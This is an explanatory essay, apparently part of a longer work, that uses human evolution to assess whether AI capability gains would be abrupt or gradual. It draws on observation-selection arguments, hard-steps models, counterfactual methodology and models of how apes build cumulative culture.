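The 2018 post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* concludes that evolution is weak evidence for discontinuity. It argues that a process of small steps which suddenly gains a lot has probably crossed a steep part of the landscape, but that we know too little about how selecting for fitness moves a species through the landscape of intelligence. A Bayes factor of 1.5 would fairly represent evidence this weak, and would raise a 20% probability of discontinuity to 27%.

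In 2020, Sammy Martin thought evolution gave little evidence either way, which corresponds to a factor close to 1. On his reading of Christiano, there may be no discontinuity to explain if we start the graph when evolution began selecting for general intelligence. Martin also inferred from the record that intelligence may need less optimisation than one would have guessed, since evolution got so far so quickly. That could make a forecast of AI's arrival earlier without changing the expected shape of the curve.

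Yudkowsky draws what sounds like a far stronger conclusion, that hominid history shows, "or very strongly hints", that there are ways to master whole swaths of domains at once. The ceiling of 1/*s* doesn't apply to this claim, because it is about which designs exist, and Christiano's story also ends with a creature that can do physics.

It would be much harder to defend the claim that the human jump "very strongly" supports jumpiness. To go from 20% to 90% confidence in a jumpy landscape on the human jump alone, someone needs a Bayes factor of at least 36. They would have to believe that a smooth landscape had less than a 3% chance of producing a jump like ours, even counting Christiano's story and every other explanation. Someone who started at 60% would need a factor of only 6. People who agree about the apes can therefore still disagree widely about jumpiness, and both the 2018 post and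 Martin conclude that AI forecasts depend mainly on what the forecaster thinks intelligence is like.

### Who gets to observe a jump

We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, but the calculation so far treats the human jump as a random observation. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this selection effect affects the related argument that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it.

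They compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve such brains. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces one. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that evolution produced it. Because of this selection effect, our existence may be no evidence at all against Hard Intelligence, even though it seems to be very strong evidence.

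These hypotheses tie smoothness to ease, but a landscape can have one without the other. It could have a sudden jump that nearly every lineage makes, or a long, gentle slope that almost none climbs. Observation selection directly affects beliefs about ease, but it affects beliefs about jumpiness only if jumps of the relevant kind are also rare.

Whether our existence is evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

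The self-sampling assumption (SSA) says you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you belong to. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% are. Your room number therefore favours heads by a factor of 100, and the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so it is already a hundred times as likely before you look at your room number. The room number cancels this exactly, so the probability of heads is 50%.

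If SSA's reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved doesn't help us tell Hard from Non-hard Intelligence. Under SIA, the same fact is almost decisive, because many more planets would contain people like us if intelligence were easy to evolve. A follower of SIA who started undecided should think Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, that person should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

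They also give reasons for discomfort with SIA. Anyone who follows it and gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. SIA also tends to favour an intermediate difficulty of evolving intelligence rather than the lowest, because if intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few observers would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years. An inference this strong from so little biology is hard to trust, but rejecting SIA means giving up the most obvious reason for thinking intelligence was easy to evolve.

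### What crows and octopuses add

Traits that observers don't need avoid most of this problem. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose someone is unsure whether it evolves on 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us. Intelligent beings could exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth favors the 100% hypothesis by a Bayes factor of 100.

Learning and memory in other lineages can be evidence in the same way. In convergent evolution, separate lineages develop a similar trait independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some tool use. Crows and ravens, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive possible thieves, and a captive crow called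 Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, separated from us for about 100 million years, may be comparable to the non-human great apes.

Our existence required only one lineage to develop good learning and memory, so the fact that several did counts against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain took astonishing luck. Shulman and Bostrom explain why this evidence is weaker than the echolocation example. An octopus brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program plays superbly but can't easily be adapted to anything else. All these animals also inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once. That ancestor may have had other lucky features that nobody has noticed. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive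 proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had.

Convergent evolution is also weak evidence about the step from ape-level to human intelligence. Several lineages reached roughly the level of an ape, but only one went on to build cities. Someone who believes in a threshold can say the others stopped just below it, while Christiano can say selection never favored further intelligence in them. Crows and octopuses are evidence about whether intelligence was easy to evolve up to that point, but they hardly change the Bayes factor for a jumpy landscape.

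### A rare combination of mutations

Suppose the human jump needed several mutations that were useless until all of them were present. The landscape would be jumpy in the strongest sense, and breeders who wanted a civilisation might see no progress for a hundred million years. Most planets with apes would never produce a civilisation. But every civilisation that did arise this way would see in its own history a sudden improvement over its nearest relatives.

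SSA and SIA give very different answers here. Suppose civilisations arise on one living planet in ten if the landscape is smooth, and on one in a million if it is jumpy and needs the rare combination. Suppose also that the prior is still 20% and that 30% of civilisations on smooth landscapes have a jump like ours in their past. Under SSA we compare civilisations, not planets, so the rarity doesn't count against the jumpy landscape. The factor is still 3.3 and the posterior 45%. Under SIA we also count how many civilisations there are. Civilisations with such a jump are 30,000 times as common on the smooth landscape, so the probability of the jumpy one falls to about one in 120,000. This penalty applies only to rare jumps, so a jumpy landscape with an easily found cliff would avoid it.

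SSA can still use information about timing. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that our evolution included a few "hard" steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the consequences with an example from Robin Hanson, in which people try to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour. Because we hear only about those who succeed, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour each, even if one of them would normally take a million years.

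In the simplest version of the model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and observers appeared with 1.1 billion left, they arrived 80% of the way through. If there are seven hard steps and all are completed while Earth is habitable, the chance of completing them that early is 0.8 to the seventh power, or 21%. With a hundred steps, it would be about one in five billion. So luck can't have sped up evolution at every stage. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

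A set of mutations that was useless until complete would count as one such step, so the model doesn't exclude it. But its timing would be surprising if it could only happen in an ape. Apes have existed for roughly 25 million years and had perhaps another billion ahead of them. If the combination was so rare that it was about equally likely to appear at any point in that period, only about 2% of civilisations that arose this way would find that it appeared in the first 25 million years. This supports Yudkowsky's view that our recent evolution probably didn't depend on an extreme fluke. The argument is weaker if the combination could have occurred in many kinds of large-brained animal, since some of these have existed for longer than apes.

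The fact that only humans have built a civilisation is weaker evidence than it looks that human-like intelligence is unlikely to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may have been no hard steps at all, and that we may have arrived late because Earth took a long time to become habitable for creatures like us. A trait can also look unique because the first species to have it prevented others from evolving it, or because other species that had it died out. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, with our own species then shutting out the others, though biologists still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, but they show that being alone today is compatible with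 our intelligence having been quite likely to evolve.

The most serious scholarly argument that one lucky change was enough to produce an ability is about language. Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick propose that a single mutation gave humans Merge, an operation that combines two linguistic units into a set that can be combined again without limit. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) accepted most of the premises for the sake of argument and calculated the probability of such an event. In their model, beneficial mutations become exponentially rarer as their effects grow, with an average advantage of about 1/30. About 5% of beneficial mutations give an advantage of at least 10%, but only about one in ten trillion doubles the number of offspring. A mutation that large would be much more likely to spread once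 it appeared, but not by nearly enough to make up for its rarity.

They then simulated lineages that accumulated mutations until the total advantage reached 100%. A single mutation was almost never enough, but typical runs needed relatively few. Almost all runs included at least one mutation that gave an advantage of 10% to 40%. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, also point to growing evidence that *Homo sapiens* emerged in several steps and from several groups.

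Observation selection can explain an improbable event, such as language arising from a single mutation, only when no easier route leads to observers. If language could also have evolved through several moderate steps, most civilisations would have got it that way, and we should expect to be one of them. But de Boer and colleagues assume that each mutation helps on its own and that the benefits add up, so their model doesn't cover a combination of mutations that is useless until complete. They also estimated the typical effect of a beneficial mutation from a small sample of viruses. A mutation that gives its carriers 20% more children may improve their reasoning by much more or much less than 20%.

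If the jump did depend on a rare combination, we would have more reason to expect a sudden gain in AI once someone found the equivalent design, but less reason to think that anyone would find it soon. The six million years since the split from chimpanzees would be an unusually short wait for such a combination. AI developers don't have to wait for mutations to coincide, and they can keep a component that is useless today because they expect to need it later. How much faster that makes them depends on whether they can recognise the missing pieces, and we can't learn that from the history of apes.

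## What makes a claim about an alternative history credible?

The Bayesian calculation depends on what would have happened in a lineage that selection had always pushed towards greater capability. No such lineage has existed, so anyone who calls the landscape jumpy or smooth is making a claim about an alternative history. Some scholars prefer not to make such claims. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that historians "should never deal in speculations about what did not happen".

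*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) gives what is probably the best reply, that people who make causal claims already rely on counterfactuals. Someone who thinks that C caused E but can't run an experiment can imagine a case without C and ask whether E would still have happened, or look for real cases that resemble the first but lack C. Comparing real cases also relies on a counterfactual. A researcher who finds that Republicans voted for Reagan more often than Democrats did, and concludes that party made the difference, has to assume that the same Democrat would have been more likely to vote for Reagan as a Republican. In statistical terms, the researcher assumes that if the voters had belonged to different parties, the other influences on their votes would not have differed systematically. Random assignment can guarantee this, within sampling error,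 but nobody assigns voters to parties at random.

The human jump is a single case, so we can hardly compare it with other real cases. Christiano says the jump happened because selection had neglected technology and culture, which implies that the rise would otherwise have been gradual. Yudkowsky attributes the jump to how cognition works, which implies that the rise would have been abrupt anyway. Refusing to discuss alternative histories would favour neither of them, since both would lose their explanations. Fearon gives no firm answer on whether counterfactual reasoning is reliable, and asks only that people who rely on it make their arguments as explicit and defensible as they can.

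### Six criteria

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for judging these arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, discusses them one by one and objects to several. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Clarity: specify what changes and what is supposed to follow from it.
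2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the change to its consequence must be compatible with each other and with the change itself.
3. Minimal rewriting: alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Consistency with theory: the connecting principles must agree with well-established theory.
5. Consistency with statistics: they must also agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
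6. Projectability: they must have testable implications elsewhere, and those implications must hold up.

The claim at issue is roughly "if evolution had selected for technology, technological ability would have risen gradually". It does poorly on the first criterion because it includes no account of how evolution would have come to select for technology.

Virmajoki illustrates this problem with his breakfast. He ate oatmeal, and asks what he would have eaten if there had been none in the kitchen. If there was none because he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. If his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread. He doesn't find the problem very serious, because we can simply imagine the oatmeal gone and everything else unchanged.

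Evolution has no target that anyone could change while leaving everything else the same. Food, predators, mates and rivals together determine which traits it favours. To make it favour technology, we would have to change one of these or have someone choose which individuals breed. We could do this in at least three ways, which lead to different histories.

### Three ways to select for technology

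A breeder could choose the parents, as in Ngo's monkey experiment. Suppose the breeder gives every ape a toolmaking test and breeds from the best tenth. The average score will rise generation after generation if the test distinguishes slightly better toolmakers from slightly worse ones and the apes pass some of that difference on to their offspring. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of steady progress. If the test were something no ape can yet do, such as smelting copper, the breeder couldn't tell which apes to breed from.

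A change of habitat could also make tools more useful. If the forest dried out, for example, most of the food might be in hard nuts and deep roots. Apes that were good with stones and digging sticks would then eat better and leave more offspring. Their toolmaking would improve until the extra food from a further improvement no longer made up for the brain tissue and years of learning it required. Being slightly closer to metallurgy would not help an ape that could already open every nut. We should therefore expect toolmaking to level off, perhaps for a very long time, and to improve further only if the habitat changed again.

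The third possibility is stronger competition between groups, so that apes do better if their group has better tools. Suppose ten groups of equal size share a region. Nine have a toolmaking score of 10 and one has a score of 20, so the regional average is 11. If the best-equipped group drives out the others within a few centuries, the average rises to 20, although no ape has been born with more ability than its parents. Before that, there might be no progress for a very long time, because an ape that spends its days teaching helps the group but may raise fewer young than a neighbour who only learns. Once several groups have good tools, each improvement puts more pressure on the other groups, and progress could accelerate.

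The same sentence about evolution can describe a steady climb, a plateau or a series of sudden replacements. The version with competing groups may describe part of what happened to our ancestors, in which case it is hardly an alternative history.

These versions also differ on the remaining criteria. Tetlock and Belkin want minimal rewriting of history, to exclude scenarios like Napoleon with missiles. A drier forest passes, since climates change often, but a breeder who supervises apes for a hundred thousand generations is nearly as far-fetched as the missiles. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, and he is surely right that the rule isn't universal. He defends it as practical advice, because we have few real cases to compare with a far-fetched one. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng make a similar point about statistical models. According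 to PoliSciData's summary of their work, even a well-specified model can give conclusions that rest on untestable assumptions when a counterfactual lies far outside the observed data. The breeder's implausibility is awkward for AI forecasters, because that version most resembles a company choosing which systems to keep.

Logical consistency is a subtler problem. The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railroads. He argued partly that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that if a theory of innovation implies that America would have had cars fifty years early, it should also imply that America would have had railroads, which contradicts Fogel's premise.

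A forecaster can make the same mistake about apes. Suppose someone argues that progress would have been gradual because every small improvement in toolmaking helps an ape survive. If that were true in ordinary forests, real apes should have accumulated those improvements over millions of years, leaving no overhang to explain the human jump. Christiano avoids this contradiction by arguing that the improvements mostly gave apes no net advantage. But then the alternative history must include something that makes them advantageous, such as a breeder or a drier forest, and the path of progress depends on which it includes.

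Virmajoki thinks objections like Elster's are too demanding. If a bacterial culture doubles every hour and has reached 4,000 cells, we can sensibly say that if there had been 8,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the growth rate rules out 8,000 at that hour. We change the number directly and leave the biology as it is. The breeder scenario comes closest to changing the selection target in this way, so a gradualist who wants a consistent story should probably choose it and accept that it is far-fetched.

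The criteria about theory, statistics and projectability all concern where the connecting principle comes from. Christiano's principle is that traits under direct selection improve in small steps. Population genetics doesn't settle whether this holds for technology, because that depends on whether each step helps without the others. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that "each school of thought can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals". Virmajoki is less disturbed, and would have each school set out the histories its theory allows so that we can see the whole range.

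That is reasonable for preparing for several futures, but a forecaster who needs a probability must still decide how far to trust each theory. The obvious way is to test the principles on other cases. A principle might hold only by accident, like Virmajoki's observation that all his shirts are from Adidas, which would stop being true if somebody gave him a different one. Gradual improvement in fast dogs might be such an accident if speed happens to depend on many small, independent changes and technology doesn't. Even a failed test may not refute a principle, since its defender can blame an auxiliary assumption. For example, if a trait changes abruptly in the laboratory, a gradualist can say that the experimenter was not really selecting for it.

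### Pearl's three steps

Tetlock and Belkin's criteria can expose a careless claim, but they don't provide a way to calculate what would have happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl provides one in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), which starts with two sentences about the murder of President Kennedy. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". For the first sentence, we keep the fact that Kennedy died and revise our beliefs about who killed him, but for the second, we change what Oswald did and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

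The second kind of reasoning requires a structural model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on background factors that the model doesn't explain. Given such a model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the background factors, or to update their probabilities.
2. Action: delete the equation for the variable to be changed, and set that variable to its new value.
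3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the changed model and the inferred background.

*24 Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Lübeck, shows how to calculate what a student, Joe, would have scored on an exam if he had done twice the homework. In the model, the score equals 0.7 times the encouragement a student receives, plus 0.4 times the homework, plus a background term for everything else. Joe received 0.5 units of encouragement, did one unit of homework and scored 1.5, so his background term is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Setting homework to 2 and keeping his encouragement and background term the same gives a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

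Even with excellent experiments, we couldn't have done this without the equations. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows why, using the example of a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match. Suppose two independent fair coins decide whether a room has oxygen and whether someone strikes a match. If we know only that there is no fire, three situations are equally likely: oxygen alone, a match alone, or neither. Only the first has oxygen, so the chance that a match would have started a fire is one in three. Now suppose a single coin decides both. If there is no fire, there is no oxygen, so the chance is zero. An experimenter who struck matches in randomly chosen rooms would get a fire half the time in either case, and could not tell from this whether the chance was one in three or zero.

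For evolution, the first step is to infer which mutations, habitats and rivals our ancestors had, given that they became human. The ambiguity about the target complicates the second step. The third step requires an equation that relates changes in apes to changes in technology. That equation is more or less the capability landscape, which the two sides disagree about.

A toy example shows how two different models can fit the same historical record. Suppose technology depends on learning ability, and the record shows technology staying at 20 for millions of years and then rising quickly to 100. One forecaster thinks technology always equals learning ability, which stayed at 20 while selection did not favor it and then rose quickly. Another thinks learning ability rose steadily throughout, but technology stays at 20 until learning ability reaches 90 and then jumps to 100.

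Suppose a breeder starts with apes whose learning ability is 20 and raises it by one point every thousand generations. In the first model, technology improves steadily for 80,000 generations. In the second, technology does not improve for 70,000 generations, and then the entire gain arrives at once. Both forecasters have followed Pearl's procedure correctly, but each forecast just reproduces the landscape its forecaster assumed.

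We can't tell from the thought experiment alone which model is right. If we could measure learning ability in extinct hominids, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise would favour the first model, and a steady climb would favour the second. Brain volume grew steadily for much of the last two million years, which is slight evidence for the second model. But brain volume is a poor proxy for learning ability, and two million years is only the later part of the period in question.

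### How experts judge alternative histories

Forecasters who discuss apes rarely write down equations. They imagine the scenario and report what seems likely. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics make such judgements. Many of these experts believed in a covering law, a general principle that is supposed to explain why events had to turn out as they did, such as the principle that nuclear deterrence keeps nuclear powers from fighting each other. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law, and who liked their explanations settled, were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different.

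This means that those experts' opinion about the story is not additional evidence for the law, though it doesn't prove that they were biased. Someone with good evidence for a law ought to be sceptical of stories in which it fails. But if Christiano expects steady progress from bred monkeys because he already believes that optimised quantities rise smoothly, his expectation shouldn't count as further evidence for that belief. The same goes for someone who expects a jump because they already believe in a threshold.

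Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments on how detail affects judgments of probability. One asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. When experts split the possible violent endings into specific scenarios and judged each separately, the probabilities added up to more than experts gave to a violent ending as a single category. Adding the probability of peace brought the total above 100%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes.

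Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that monkeys bred for technology would still have advanced in a jump. We then ask about four ways it might happen: speech arrives late and changes everything, a critical population size lets knowledge accumulate, a rare mutation completes a set, or one group replaces all the others. If each one seems plausible enough to get 10%, the total is 40%, double the original estimate, even though the person has learned nothing new about monkeys.

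The higher figure isn't necessarily the wrong one, because people do overlook possibilities until somebody describes them. The only certain error is a total above 100%. A writer who describes several vivid mechanisms for a jump but gives gradual improvement a single sentence will make a jump seem more likely than the evidence warrants, and the opposite treatment would favour gradualism. A forecaster can guard against these errors by describing the gradual histories in as much detail as the abrupt ones and making all the probabilities add up to 100%.

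### From apes to AI by analogy

Forecasters get from evolution to AI by analogy, and philosophers have studied when an analogy supports its conclusion.

Counting similarities isn't enough to support an argument by analogy, because a real similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Peter Achinstein, who noticed that being the same colour has the same logical properties among swans as being congruent has among line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody should expect the same of congruent line segments.

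In 1966, Mary Hesse set three conditions for a scientific analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the feature we want to project from one case to the other, and the cases must not differ in any essential property or causal relation. For example, physicists had learned a lot about heat by treating it as a fluid, but on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

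According to the encyclopedia, these requirements are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was good because the properties were so strongly correlated.

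Paul Bartha's later account keeps the core of Hesse's requirements and allows for cases like Franklin's. The better-known case must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection between the shared features and the feature we want to project. We must also have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the other case, so the two cases must not differ in any feature on which the connection depends.

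Evolution and AI developers both try many variants and keep the ones that do well, and the analogy projects a sudden large gain from evolution to AI. To meet Bartha's first condition, a forecaster has to say how that process led to a sudden gain in our ancestors. If the landscape explains the gain, the forecaster has to argue that AI developers face a similar landscape. If the gain came because evolution had long neglected technology, an AI field that had neglected nothing important would differ from evolution in a critical way. Which differences between evolution and AI matter therefore depends on how the bred monkeys would have fared. Until we know that, pointing out that computers aren't made of neurons, or that AI research moves much faster than evolution, doesn't show that the analogy fails.

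Franklin didn't need a causal explanation because he had a dozen correlated properties and could test his inference by putting up a rod. The human jump happened once, in one lineage, so there is no correlation to use in place of an explanation.

How good an analogy has to be also depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might be inhabited, since they orbit the sun and rotate as the Earth does. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this "not unplausible" because the conclusion was so weak, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about what life requires. The encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that make an idea worth investigating from arguments that give it some degree of probability. The human jump is enough to make a sudden jump in AI worth investigating, and Yudkowsky claimed little more than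 that in 2008 when he said it "lightly suggests" a threshold.

Darwin was similarly modest about his analogy from breeders to nature, which ran in the opposite direction to the monkey experiment. In an 1860 letter he wrote that the results of domestic breeding, together with what he knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He proposed testing it by whether it explained a large number of facts, and he thought it did.

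## Would chimpanzees have gained culture gradually if selected for it?

Ngo made the most detailed attempt to answer this question in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, where he asked what had kept other apes from developing culture like ours and what the answer implied about Christiano's alternative history. He considered culture rather than technology or science because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing and building on other people's knowledge, and because the beginnings of culture are easier to picture than those of science. The relevant kind of culture is cumulative culture, in which knowledge grows because each generation learns from the last and adds to it.

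Ngo distinguishes general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as recognising faces and reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees have pretty good general and social skills but lack the cultural skills behind the human jump. He sees no sign of a simple language in any nonhuman animal, even parrots, which form words easily. The table gives his three possible explanations and his probability that each is the most important. The last column adds what a breeder selecting apes for culture would probably see if that explanation were right.

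| Why other apes lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What the breeder would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful until general and social skills are near the human level | 40% | Little culture for a long time, then a rapid rise |
| Selection doesn't directly favour it, because it needs several parties | 45% | A gradual rise that starts early |
| It is too complex for a species without those other skills | 15% | A long wait for the other skills, then perhaps a rapid rise |

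Ngo called these "very very rough estimates". He also put a 50% probability on the claim that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He used this to assess whether human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along.

Readers disagreed about which answer favoured which side. One took "no" to mean that our ancestors had crossed a sharp threshold. Another thought "yes" supported a jump, because if a simple change could transform an ape, one might also transform an AI. Ngo then explained that by "simple" he meant changes that could result from perhaps 100,000 years of medium-strength selection for early culture, without bigger brains or better social skills. That is about 4,000 generations, a small part of the time since our split from chimpanzees.

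### What apes already learn from one another

A breeder selecting chimpanzees for culture would have some culture to build on. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that researchers now largely agree that all great apes have cultures. Archaeological digs described in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* show that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. *Learning curves and teaching when acquiring nut-cracking in humans and chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bombjaková et al., 2019) compared chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire with human foragers in the Republic of Congo who crack the same kind of nut. Both species learned slowly at first, made similar mistakes and needed years of practice.

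The main dispute is about how apes learn. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, explain why this matters with the example of an early hominid that discovers how to strike useful flakes from a stone. Its companions spend time near the same stones, and some of them work out the technique for themselves, which biologists call local enhancement. A tradition passed on this way can last for thousands of years without accumulating improvements. If a talented individual finds a better way to strike, the others don't pick it up, because every learner starts from scratch. Learners who copy the actions they see can start from the improved technique and improve it again.

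Kalan and Tennie report that experiments have found no clear sign that captive apes spontaneously copy actions, even those of other apes or their own mothers. Field researchers have long objected that captive apes are a poor guide to wild ones, and the question remains open. Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) report evidence of broad-scale observational learning in wild chimpanzees in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*.

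Researchers also disagree about whether other animals have cumulative culture. In 1996 Boyd and Richerson gave potato washing by Japanese macaques as an example of a behaviour each monkey could learn alone. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* describes a later review of 50 years of research on the behaviour, which concluded that the macaques do have cumulative culture, "at least in a simple form". *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* describes the main differences between humans and their relatives as differences in copying mechanism and scale. If the difference is mostly in scale, a breeder could start by selecting the apes that copy best. If apes don't copy actions at all without training, the breeder would have to select for some other trait first.

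### When better copying pays off

The explanation that culture's benefits come late has the most explicit model. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group that starts with two of the ten simple traits, such as ways of using a tool, that someone could invent from scratch. At each step the group invents another of these traits, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these events and ran each simulation for 5,000 steps. They used the loss rate (the share of events that are losses) as a stand-in for copying fidelity, because traits last longer when learners copy them accurately.

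The loss rate mattered most by far, accounting for 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture. Combination accounted for 30% when considered alone, and new invention had no significant effect. Cumulative culture didn't develop at loss rates above 0.5. At 0.5 it was possible to a limited extent, and at 0.4 the number, complexity and usefulness of traits increased sharply. Lewis and Laland concluded that small improvements in fidelity could lead to cumulative culture without any major change in brain architecture.

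Part of this threshold follows from counting. At a loss rate of 0.5, gains and losses balance, so the number of traits doesn't tend to grow. At 0.4, 60 events in every hundred add a trait and 40 remove one, so 5,000 events leave the group with about 1,000 traits. By the same arithmetic, a loss rate of 0.45 would leave about 500 traits and 0.49 about 100. Lewis and Laland tested loss rates only in steps of 0.1, so at least for the number of traits, the apparent jump between 0.5 and 0.4 may be a steady increase that starts just below 0.5. Even so, a group with a loss rate just below 0.5 keeps gaining traits as long as the conditions last. Over evolutionary time, a slight improvement in copying could separate a species with a few dozen traditions from one whose culture keeps growing.

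*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which simulates brains and social learning evolving together, also found a threshold. When social learning was already widespread at the start, it and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When most individuals began by learning alone, the threshold was nearly 100%. The modellers caution that they deliberately made things hard for social learning, which may exaggerate the result.

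Ngo makes the same point with a simpler calculation. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and then passes it on to one other learner. The expected number of attempts, up to and including the first failure, is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90% fidelity and 20 at 95%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles how long a skill lasts on average, and with it the time in which somebody might improve the skill.

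Now suppose a breeder selects for better copying and fidelity rises by one percentage point at each step, from 80% to 98%.

| Fidelity | Steps completed | Expected chain length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 5 |
| 85% | 5 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 15 | 20 |
| 96% | 16 | 25 |
| 97% | 17 | 33.3 |
| 98% | 18 | 50 |

Chain length grows by 45 over the 18 steps, but the first ten steps add 5 and the last three add 30. Most of the benefit comes at the end, even though the breeder selects for the same thing throughout and fidelity rises at a constant rate. Steady selection on a trait can therefore produce an abrupt outcome, so Christiano needs more than a steady selection target to show that our ancestors' progress would have been gradual.

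Among other things, the calculation leaves out that real animals have more than one potential learner, so a skill can survive many failures. If chimpanzees had passed nut cracking along a single chain for 4,000 years, or about 160 generations, they would have needed a fidelity of over 99% for a chain of that length to be typical. It is far more likely that many youngsters learned from each generation and that some worked out much of the technique themselves, so we can't infer fidelity from how long a tradition has lasted. Lewis and Laland note that nobody has measured typical copying fidelity in any species, so we don't know whether chimpanzees are at the flat end of the curve or the steep one.

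Ngo also considers group size. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has argued that our ancestors' brains grew to handle larger social groups, and culture may become much more useful when there are more people to learn from. If so, a breeder who selected for culture in small groups might see little benefit until the groups grew.

### Fishing is easier to teach than house-building

A commenter on Ngo's post objected that the chain calculation treats all skills as equally easy to copy. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill might become teachable abruptly, while the number of teachable skills rises gradually.

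Suppose a skill lasts long enough to be useful if learners copy it with at least 95% fidelity, and that apes copy the easiest skill with 94% fidelity, the next with 93%, and so on. If each step of selection adds one percentage point of fidelity to every skill, the apes gain one lasting skill per step, and the total grows steadily without a jump.

Ngo thought this was a good point and said his argument wasn't conclusive. He added that fidelity probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others, as they are in cumulative culture. If any two of the apes' skills could combine into a third, ten skills would allow 45 combinations and twenty would allow 190. That growth accelerates, but smoothly. A jump would require many skills to depend on one that arrives late, as much of human knowledge depends on language.

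### Why would an ape help another to learn?

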